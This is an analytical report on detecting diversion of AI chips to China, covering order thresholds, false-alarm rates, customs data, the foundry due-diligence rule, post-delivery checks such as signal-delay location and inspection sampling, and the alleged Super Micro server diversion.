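A buyer who knows the reporting threshold can stay below it. If BIS required a report on any customer that bought 300 chips within 12 months, an evader could buy 37 eight-chip servers, or 296 chips, through each of several companies. The seller can look for this by comparing the numbers of orders just below and just above the threshold. In an ordinary market the two should be similar, so 40 orders for 280 to 299 chips and only three for 300 to 319 would suggest that buyers are avoiding the threshold.

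Chips are sold in fixed units, which complicates the comparison. Four 72-chip racks make 288 chips, so an honest customer could land just under a threshold of 300. An order for 37 eight-chip servers, or 296 chips, is harder to explain, particularly if three customers place the same order. A seller can also keep its internal thresholds secret and change them from time to time, which a regulator that publishes its rules can't do.

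Nvidia has used some kind of size threshold to trigger inspections. In one case in Epoch AI's collection, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. The inspection apparently failed, since Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted to China.

### A worked order

The following customer is invented. An 18-month-old company that rents out computing power asks to buy 14 GB200 racks, containing 1,008 chips, for $49 million. It bought 80 chips of the same type in the past year. It has signed tenants for 200 chips and leases a hall with 1.2 megawatts available. It has raised $8 million and earned $3 million since its founding.

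| Baseline | What the seller would expect | The order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 200 chips (80, times 2.5 for market growth) | 1,008 chips | 5 times the expected amount |
| Similar customers | Median of 256 chips; flag above about 2,000 | 1,008 chips | Score of 1.3; not unusual |
| Purpose and site | 200 chips; at most 1.2 megawatts | 1,008 chips; 2.9 megawatts with cooling | 5 times the tenants' needs and 2.4 times the power |
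| Finances | At most $11 million without borrowing | $49 million | 4.5 times all the money it is known to have had |

The order looks normal for an AI cloud but not for this one. Three of the four checks raise flags, but the seller shouldn't simply count them, because the history and the finances partly reflect the same fact, that the company is young and small. Any ambitious startup would fail both checks. The lack of power is more serious, since even a well-funded startup can't run 14 racks on 1.2 megawatts.

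The company may still have an innocent explanation, such as having just won a large tenant, borrowed against the contract and leased a second hall. If so, it can name the tenant, the lender and the site, and the seller can confirm each deal with the other party. The BIS flag for customers with no purchases before October 2022 also applies, but it gives no further reason for suspicion because the company didn't exist then.

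An order for 200 chips from the same company would have passed every test. It would have matched the company's growth and tenants, and the chips would have drawn about 0.6 megawatts and cost just under $10 million. A smuggler who understood the baselines would place a 200-chip order with each of five sellers.

### Why most alarms are false

When diversion is rare, even a much better test than incorporation dates produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 10,000 orders are diversions, and a test flags 80% of the diversions and 5% of the honest orders. It would flag 40 diversions and about 500 honest orders.

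| | Diversions | Honest orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | about 500 | about 540 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,450 | about 9,460 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only about 7% of the flagged orders are diversions, so a seller that refused every flagged order would turn away about 12 honest customers for every smuggler. The flag is still informative because it raises the chance that an order is a diversion from 0.5% to 7%, while the chance for an unflagged order is only about 0.1%.

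Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on what each one leads to. If a reviewer needs a day per alarm to make calls and check documents, 540 alarms would occupy two or three people for a year. That seems a modest cost for a company that takes 10,000 orders for AI servers. The bigger danger is that reviewers who find nothing wrong 12 times out of 13 will stop checking carefully, as the staff at Masters did.

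The result also depends heavily on how common diversion is. If 300 of the 10,000 orders were diversions, the same test would produce 240 true alarms and 485 false ones, so a third of the alarms would be real. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 amounted to roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. That figure can't be converted into a share of orders, because nobody knows how large the typical diverted order is. Nobody knows what share of diversions existing checks catch, either. For its estimate, Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%.

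#### Adding a second signal

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if it is independent of the first, so that honest orders that fail the first test are no more likely than other honest orders to fail the second. Suppose the second test also flags 80% of diversions and 5% of honest orders. Then 32 of the 50 diversions and about 25 of the 9,950 honest orders would fail both tests. More than half of the remaining alarms would be real, but the seller would miss 18 diversions instead of 10.

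| Which orders the seller reviews | Diversions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by the first test | 40 | about 500 | 7% |
| Those flagged by both tests | 32 | about 25 | 56% |
| Those flagged by either test | 48 | about 970 | 5% |

The seller can make a phone call when only one test flags an order and carry out a full investigation when both do.

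Most of the benefit disappears if the two signals overlap. If half of the honest orders that fail the first test also fail the second, about 250 false alarms remain, and only 11% of the alarms are real. "The company is new" and "the order is far above its past purchases" overlap because every new company has a short purchase history.

A second signal is more likely to be independent if it comes from a source the customer doesn't control and measures something other than order size. The power a grid operator has allocated to a site is a good candidate, unlike the customer's own statement that it has enough power.

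### Trade data as a check on sellers' records

Customs records offer a check from outside the supply chain. When one country exports servers to another, both normally record the shipment, so a large difference between their records may mean that someone has hidden part of the trade. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

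A gap in that direction makes sense, because a smuggler risks more in Malaysia than in China, where selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal. False declarations can produce such a gap. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million at the country's main airport. According to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), the paperwork described them as electric components. If the servers had got through, Malaysia's figures would not have shown them as servers.

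Gaps also have other causes. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reports that China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States in 2025 than US customs recorded arriving. Tariff evasion unrelated to chips may explain much of that difference. Countries may also value the same goods differently or assign a shipment to the country it passed through. A $3 billion gap in one type of product is therefore good reason to investigate a route, but it doesn't prove that any particular company smuggled anything.

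A surge in imports is even harder to interpret. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, against $4.877 billion in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 were up 366% on a year earlier. Smuggling could explain part of this, but so could new data centres, a rush to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule, and purchases by the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. The figures also need care, because the two outlets give different totals for that March, $2.40 billion and $1.87 billion, although both cite Taiwan's trade agency.

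Records of individual shipments are more specific, but they reveal much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the gap that Epoch AI found for Malaysia alone. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, so a smuggler could avoid being counted by describing the goods vaguely. According to Tom's Hardware, records for some of the high-value shipments listed no weight or freight cost and had suspiciously round import values. A customs authority could search for those signs automatically.

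An investigator can check sellers' records by comparing the total deliveries they report to a country with that country's imports. If sellers list $2 billion of AI servers for a country that imported $5 billion, the other $3 billion either came through channels the sellers don't know about or consists of other equipment. A smaller version of this check pointed to a gap in Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a public database that uses customs and production data to estimate where chips end up. It puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

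The comparison is much more useful with company names, which national totals don't include. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. With both the shipment and buyer records, Malaysian officials could match each import declaration to a sale and look for buyers missing from Nvidia's records.

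## Signals from chip foundries and data centre equipment suppliers

A restricted buyer can design its own AI chips and pay a foundry abroad to make them. The National Law Review lists this, along with renting and diversion, as one of three ways companies in China have obtained advanced computing power. No reseller handles such chips, so the foundry and the company that packages them have the best chance of noticing a suspicious order.

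### Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei obtained chips from TSMC that had been ordered in another company's name. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, TSMC made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and they turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. In an August 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China called Sophgo a front company and said Huawei had obtained millions of Ascend logic dies (bare pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) this way.

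*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says foundries found it hard to detect customers who misstated a chip's performance. A customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and even when analysis is allowed, it is hard to work out from the file how fast the finished chip will be.

Packaging can also hide a chip's final specifications from the foundry. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product as a red flag if it had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory. But a customer could order dies with 45 billion transistors each and have another company package them in pairs, with memory, as 90-billion-transistor chips. BIS also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were fast enough to need a licence.

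### The January 2025 foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) relies on a chip's manufacturing process and transistor count because both are easier to verify than its speed. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can establish the transistor count with the packaging company.

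Foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it comes from a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer, or has non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. This covers most leading-edge chips, including those in phones. The law firm ArentFox Schiff sets out three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorised".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests to its characteristics, chiefly that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
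3. A packaging company approved by BIS makes the attestation.

The count is for the finished package, so a customer can't get under the limit by splitting a chip into several dies.

Approved designers are companies that a committee of US agencies has vetted. The original list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Tesla, and a separate list had 24 packaging companies. The committee considers a company's ownership, its record on export controls and its history of buying advanced chips. Companies from restricted countries are ineligible because they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

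An authorised designer hasn't been through that vetting. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no location or ultimate parent in a restricted country, and agree to give the foundry information for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off for this status from April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied for approval, and loses it 180 days after applying. An honest designer could therefore lose its status because of a slow review.

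Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. Each report names the designer, the products and the quantity sold, and includes a KYC form. The form covers whether the designer is a real business, whether it or any other party is on a US restricted list, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If any answer raises a red flag, the foundry must resolve it before going ahead.

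BIS put this duty on foundries because few of them can make such chips, while many companies design them. The reports give BIS information about newcomers that it would otherwise lack, but they arrive with a delay. For example, a sale on 1 February falls in the quarter ending 30 April, and the report is due on 31 May, almost four months after the sale.

The rule would have made Sophgo's order much harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorised. According to the letter, the exports were unpackaged dies, so TSMC could not have relied on packaging the chips itself. TSMC would have needed either a licence or an attestation of the transistor count from an approved packaging company.

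A hidden client could still order chips through an approved designer. Broadcom and Marvell, both on BIS's approved list, design custom chips for other companies. The foundry's quarterly reports don't cover approved designers, so BIS depends on those designers to check their own clients.

### What changed in November 2026

Until November 2026 it was unclear how far the foundry rule applied. The rule set out when a foundry should treat a chip as controlled, but the requirement for a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. In the letter, the committee chairman complained that this left doubt about whether TSMC could ship bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. Tom's Hardware reported that the government had said it would not enforce the foundry rule. The report seems to confuse the two rules, since the law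 firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) wrote that the foundry rule remained in effect, and BIS has since amended it.

The November rule closes the gap. The National Law Review explains that a foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to send a controlled AI chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

The rule also removes the second and third ways of overcoming the presumption, which rely on transistor counts, if the designer is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or a country on one of three US lists of countries of concern, or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. Foundries have to check location and parent separately. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company fails both checks, and a Chinese-owned design office in Germany fails the parent check.

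In the Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) writes that the US measure targets Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count under the limit and order from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. 이 also expects Samsung and Korean packaging companies to suffer, because small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

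Some of the burden falls on designers that nobody suspects. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli companies can't qualify as authorised, so those that design advanced AI chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS could limit this disruption by deciding their applications for approval quickly.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chipmakers' trade body, argued that the January 2025 rule caught too many harmless chips. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which are unlikely to be used for AI training. If BIS worried that someone might combine these smaller chips, it could exclude those with high-bandwidth memory or connections between dies from the exemption. With that condition, the request seems reasonable because it would free compliance staff to examine larger chips.

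The association also wanted an exemption for prototypes. Several customers often share one wafer to test their designs, and each receives a few hundred dies. As a fallback, the association proposed a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer in each shared run. If every die were as fast as an H100, 600 would total 9.5 million TPP, a little under the threshold for data centres. Prototypes would probably be much slower, but a customer could take part in many runs, so an annual limit would be safer.

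The association's objection about timing is harder to answer. When the designer is neither approved nor authorised and another company does the packaging, the foundry needs that company's attestation before it ships the wafer. The packaging company has not yet received the chip, so it can only attest to the planned design, which a dishonest customer could falsify. The association asked BIS to drop the attestation requirement for shipments to approved packaging companies. BIS could instead let the foundry ship the wafer on a provisional attestation and require a second one, based on the finished chip, before the chip leaves the packaging plant.

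The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. These do no computing but help the manufacturing process work evenly across the die. Excluding them would keep honest designers from exceeding 30 billion because of dummies alone, but it would also give dishonest designers a reason to label working transistors as dummies.

### Memory, networks, power, cooling and buildings

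A foundry can detect a hidden chip, but someone with smuggled chips never deals with a foundry. They still need somewhere to run the chips, and have to buy other equipment from companies with no duty to ask about AI. The times in the table are approximate, and shortages can lengthen all of them.

| Product | How specific it is to AI | Typical order before operation | Who has the information now |
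|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | High | Six months to a year | Three manufacturers; BIS, when a sale needs a licence |
| Network equipment | High for switches that link AI chips; otherwise low | A few months to a year | Manufacturers and resellers |
| Transformers | Low | Often two years or more | Manufacturers and electricity companies |
| Backup generators | Low | One to two years | Manufacturers; some permit authorities |
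| Cooling | High for liquid cooling of dense racks; low for ordinary chillers | Six months to a year | Manufacturers and installers |
| Construction | Moderate | One to three years | Contractors and planning authorities |

High-bandwidth memory is the most specific of these products, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. They sell it mainly to companies that design or package chips, so their records are more useful for finding undeclared chip production than data centres. An H100 carries five stacks of this memory, so an unknown designer that ordered 50,000 stacks could equip about 10,000 such chips. If the designer had told its foundry that the product was a phone processor, the foundry would have good reason to stop work once it learned of the order. But the foundry and the memory maker have no routine way to compare what the customer told them. Morrison Foerster notes that the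 November control on data centres does not cover this memory, although BIS has restricted some exports of it since December 2024.

Network equipment can show what a group of chips is for. Training one large model requires fast links between thousands of chips, whereas serving separate customers with the same chips can be done with slower links. Nvidia sells both chips and switches, so it could look for a data centre operator that bought enough switches for 8,000 chips but only 2,000 chips. The operator may be planning to expand or using AMD chips, but it may also have bought the other 6,000 on the black market. Training methods that need less communication between chips will weaken this signal.

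Orders for transformers and generators give the earliest but least specific warning. They reveal how much power a site will have, but a factory or hospital campus may need the same equipment. An electricity company can later see whether the site's load is high and almost constant day and night, as it is at a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the US Energy Information Administration's count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Governments can evidently find large constant loads, though a search for AI data centres would also find cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Malaysia's planned disclosure of chip imports and power use would help to distinguish them.

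How strongly a cooling order suggests a large computing facility depends on the equipment. A supermarket could order an ordinary chiller, but few buyers outside computing need liquid cooling for racks that draw 140 kilowatts each. A building contractor may know more than the cooling supplier, including the floor loading and the power supply to each row of racks. Secrecy about the client is weak evidence of wrongdoing in construction, because honest developers often build under a project name or a shell company to keep land prices down and competitors uninformed.

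No government appears to combine these suppliers' records. Requiring every maker of transformers or chillers to report its customers would produce many reports about hospitals and factories. It would be more practical to limit reporting to equipment with few uses outside AI, such as liquid cooling for dense racks, and to compare the reports with chip sales. If a site installed cooling for 140 GB200 racks and began drawing 20 megawatts, but no seller had recorded delivering chips there, an inspector would have reason to ask where the site's chips came from.

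### Whether to track chips or buildings

Most proposals for international AI agreements would track both chips and data centres. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance of possible data centres. The disagreement is over which method inspectors can rely on when the results conflict, and where to spend a limited budget.

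The main argument for monitoring chips is that few companies supply them. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory, so inspectors could count nearly every new chip at a few plants and follow it to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this works at any threshold, whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100, because the registry covers each chip individually. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

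Chip tracking helps much less with hardware already in use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even a known owner may not reveal where its chips are.

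Data centres can't be moved, and satellites can photograph them without the host country's permission. Monitoring data centres also covers smuggled chips and chips from factories that inspectors can't enter. But Epoch AI's search for data centres accounted for only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency with access to electricity records would find more.

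As chip production grows, tracking new chips would cover a rising share of the world's AI computing power. If the computing power that chipmakers add each year kept growing 2.5-fold and tracking began today, chips sold before then would provide roughly 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. These older chips would soon matter much less for export controls or for keeping track of leading developers. They would remain a problem for a treaty that bans training above a fixed amount of computation until they wore out, because a million untraced chips can do the same amount of work whatever their share of the total.

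A limited budget is probably best spent on tracking new chips from the factory and searching for buildings mainly when an agreement begins. If the tracking worked, few new chips would reach hidden sites after that. Inspectors would still need to do some later searches for buildings to check whether the tracking was working.

### Why smaller sites are harder to find

Searching for data centre buildings works best for sites of 10 megawatts or more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size (70% confidence interval). The estimate probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites, and the number must have grown since, but inspectors could still examine each candidate.

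A 10-megawatt data centre looks unusual from above because it can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It detected every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, but four sites are too few to establish exactly where detection fails.

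The table shows how the task changes with size. The last column assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest training limit among the treaty proposals.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Data centres at least this large (2023 estimate) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
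| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between the figures above and below | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10 months |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could therefore break the strictest limit in a month while looking like a mid-sized office building. With newer chips, it would need only about six GB200 racks. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits into a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much power. A smaller site also has fewer employees who might report it and generates fewer permits and company documents.

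These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. An operator could put the chips inside a factory that already has cooling towers and a large, steady power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The million or so chips that might remain untraced set a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is probably far smaller because those chips probably belong to many owners.

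## Checking where hardware goes after delivery

Inspectors can't reliably find a hidden site of a few thousand chips, so it helps to notice when chips leave a known one. Avellar and Grunewald examine several checks that a seller, an auditor or BIS could make after delivery. The table lists the main ones, roughly from cheapest to most expensive to introduce. The ratings are again the two researchers' untested judgements.

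| Check | What it can prove | Who can do it | Cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling shipping documents | The records agree that the goods reached the declared address | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Staff time, part of which software could save | Low |
| Remote video | Machines with the right labels were in view at the time | Auditor or BIS | Cameras and staff time, but no travel | Medium |
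| Site inspection | The sampled chips were present that day, and worked if the inspector tested them | Auditor or BIS | About $3,000 a visit, on one estimate | High |
| Short-notice return | The sampled chips were within a day or two's reach | BIS, with embassy staff | A chip registry, secure storage and trained staff | High |
| Signal delay | A running chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Chip designer, at BIS's request | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | High |

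Checking chips' locations by signal delay is expensive to set up but cheap to use. A network covering a million chips would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year.

### Shipping documents

To reconcile documents, the checker picks some chips at random and follows their records from the factory to the final site. The licence, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement should list the same parties, quantities and destination. The checker then compares them with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (which describes the cargo and names the parties) and the warehouse's receiving log. If the carrier delivered 50 servers and the warehouse logged 46, the checker needs an explanation for the missing four.

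BIS could do part of this from Washington, because exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States. But people can forge documents, and chips are harder to trace once a foreign reseller owns them. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use the check mainly to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. It would do little to catch a front company, whose purchase looks legitimate until the goods arrive.

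### Video and site inspections

An auditor can watch a data centre through fixed cameras or direct its staff as they carry a camera around. Each fixed camera should sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware and stand in view of another camera, which records any tampering. On a walkthrough, the auditor asks for things the staff can't prepare, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code the auditor has just given them. These precautions matter more now that software can generate convincing video in real time.

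An inspector on site can do more than a camera can, including switching machines on. Before the visit, the company submits its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will attend. The inspector then checks a random sample of chips against the inventory. A serial number on a label is weak evidence because anyone can move it. A stronger test is to have a running chip sign a random number with its built-in secret key, which a replica can't do.

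Poor records limit what an inspector can conclude. BIS knows roughly how many chips a company has received, but most companies don't have to keep a log of the chips they still hold. Data centres approved under BIS's validated end-user programme must keep such logs and report twice a year. Extending that requirement to other large buyers would give inspectors a list to check against.

Even a perfect inspection covers only the declared site on one day. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on known facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. BIS also has too few staff to visit every buyer, so it has to save visits for large or suspicious customers.

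### Short-notice returns

Instead of visiting, BIS could tell an owner to send in specific chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest allowing 24 to 48 hours for delivery to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established courier. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and send it back. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

Data centres already replace failed chips, so removing a few more shouldn't disrupt them much. In a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. Newer systems complicate this. A GB200 board holds two AI chips and a processor, and the owner would have to send the whole board.

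The larger obstacle is that BIS has no registry of who owns each serial number. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped label. The two researchers suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Their "high" rating may be generous if owners get the full 48 hours. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler who still controlled the chips might bring a few back in time. Recovering dozens from several Chinese buyers would be much harder. BIS could shorten the deadline and have the courier collect the chips from the declared data centre.

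### Signal delay

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and receives it back within 5 milliseconds, signed with the chip's secret key, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server, which rules out China.

Replies from chips that are where they should be are often delayed, because they pass through the host computer's software and the public internet. The verifier has to allow for this delay, and a smuggler can use the allowance to relay replies from farther away over a fast private line. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each millisecond of allowance hides about 100 kilometres of fibre. In its simulation of an ordinary 5G connection, accepting 99.9% of replies from correctly located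 chips required an allowance of 39 milliseconds. That could hide almost 4,000 kilometres, which is more than the roughly 2,500 kilometres between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Data centres normally use wired connections, where delays should vary less.

Rajaraman and colleagues would build a 5G radio into the chip's package and have a licensed operator run a cell at each approved site. In their simulation, this cut the timing slack to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. However, the design needs new chips, and the simulation included only one device per cell, while a real cell might serve thousands.

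Researchers have built a basic version of delay-based location for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia's related fleet-monitoring software is optional, so an operator can remove it. If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department would have to require some form of location check. Missing reports would then be a warning sign, and a customer that bought 1,000 chips but had only 700 reporting would need to account for the other 300.

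A chip can't respond to a location check while it is in transit or in a warehouse. A customer could therefore claim that its unresponsive chips were in storage, and an inspector would have to visit the warehouse to verify this.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence of finding at least one missing chip, that chance must be no more than 5%. The required sample, rounded up, is:

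**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

| Share of chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a state laboratory were hiding 600 of its 10,000 chips, 6% would be missing and a sample of 49 would be enough. For a given share missing, the total number of chips hardly matters unless it is small. When 10% are missing, an inspector needs to sample 29 chips from a large stock but only 25 from a stock of 100, because each chip checked leaves noticeably fewer to choose from.

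How inspectors group the chips affects how many they need to check. Suppose one customer has diverted all 4,000 of its chips in a region that holds a million. Only 0.4% of the region's chips are missing, so inspectors sampling the whole region would need to check 748 chips for a 95% chance of finding a missing one. If they sampled that customer separately, checking a single chip would reveal the diversion. BIS should sample each large customer separately and check more chips from those with red flags.

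The formula also assumes that the inspector selects chips at random. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server adds little to checking one. An inspector who wants 59 independent checks should open 59 servers. At ten minutes each, that takes about ten hours.

An honest owner can also fail an inspection. If a data centre replaces 0.45% of its chips in a year and nobody updates the list, a sample of 299 chips has a 74% chance of including at least one that is no longer there. Inspectors need the replacement records before they treat one missing serial number as evidence of smuggling.

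The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the inspector will recognise when a chip is missing. If replicas fool the inspector half the time, finding a 10% loss takes 59 checks instead of 29, and no sample is large enough if they fool the inspector every time.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to divert its products to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior executive responsible for winning business. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The details below come from the prosecutors' account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, unless another source is cited.

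Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to the buyer. A logistics company then put them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment dates the start of the conspiracy to about October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* places the buyer in Thailand and names Alibaba as the recipient, but Alibaba denies receiving the hardware.

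The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in total in 2024 and 2025. The Wire China puts this at one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned. Prosecutors have specified that at least $510 million of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

At the prices used earlier, about $31,000 for each H100 or $49,000 for each GB200 chip, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 50,000 to 80,000 chips. They would need about 80 to 150 megawatts. In a single cluster, they could perform about 2.5 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Deliveries took two years and the buyer may have resold to several customers, so this is an upper limit on what one developer could have received.

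#### The warning signs at each stage

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits.

| When | Warning sign | Who could see it | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2024 | One buyer grew to about a twentieth of revenue | Super Micro's sales, finance and compliance staff | Compliance staff held shipments; Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds |
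| As orders grew | The buyer needed a very large data centre | Compliance staff, who could have contacted the landlords | Chang helped produce false leases |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million of servers in about three weeks | Super Micro's sales and compliance staff | The servers went on to China |
| After deliveries | The buyer wanted new servers repacked in unmarked boxes | The logistics company | It repacked them for shipment to China |
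| August 2025 | The buyer was keeping expensive new servers in a warehouse | Super Micro's auditors | The defendants displayed replicas |
| December 2025 | Some of the same replicas, with reattached labels | The Commerce Department's inspector; anyone viewing the warehouse cameras | Sun made false statements to the inspector |

The three weeks in spring 2025 stand out against this buyer's history. The servers allegedly diverted in those weeks came to about $170 million a week, while the buyer's purchases averaged about $24 million a week over the two years. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect just after those weeks, so a compliance officer might have attributed the surge to that deadline.

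The warehouse was probably the clearest sign. AI servers earn an honest buyer nothing while they sit in boxes, and they lose value as newer chips arrive. A company that had spent billions of dollars on servers should have been able to show most of them running, with electricity bills consistent with that. It could have used false leases to suggest that it had space for them, but a grid operator's records would have been much harder to fake.

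The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers for Super Micro's auditors. According to KEYT, a California television station, one auditor allegedly received photos and videos of the staged servers while enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer. Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the government's visit.

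Switching on one randomly chosen server would have exposed the replicas. A larger sample wouldn't have helped if every machine on display was a replica. Checking the visitors' names in advance could have exposed the false assistant, and rotating auditors without telling the sales team would have made it harder to arrange a friendly auditor.

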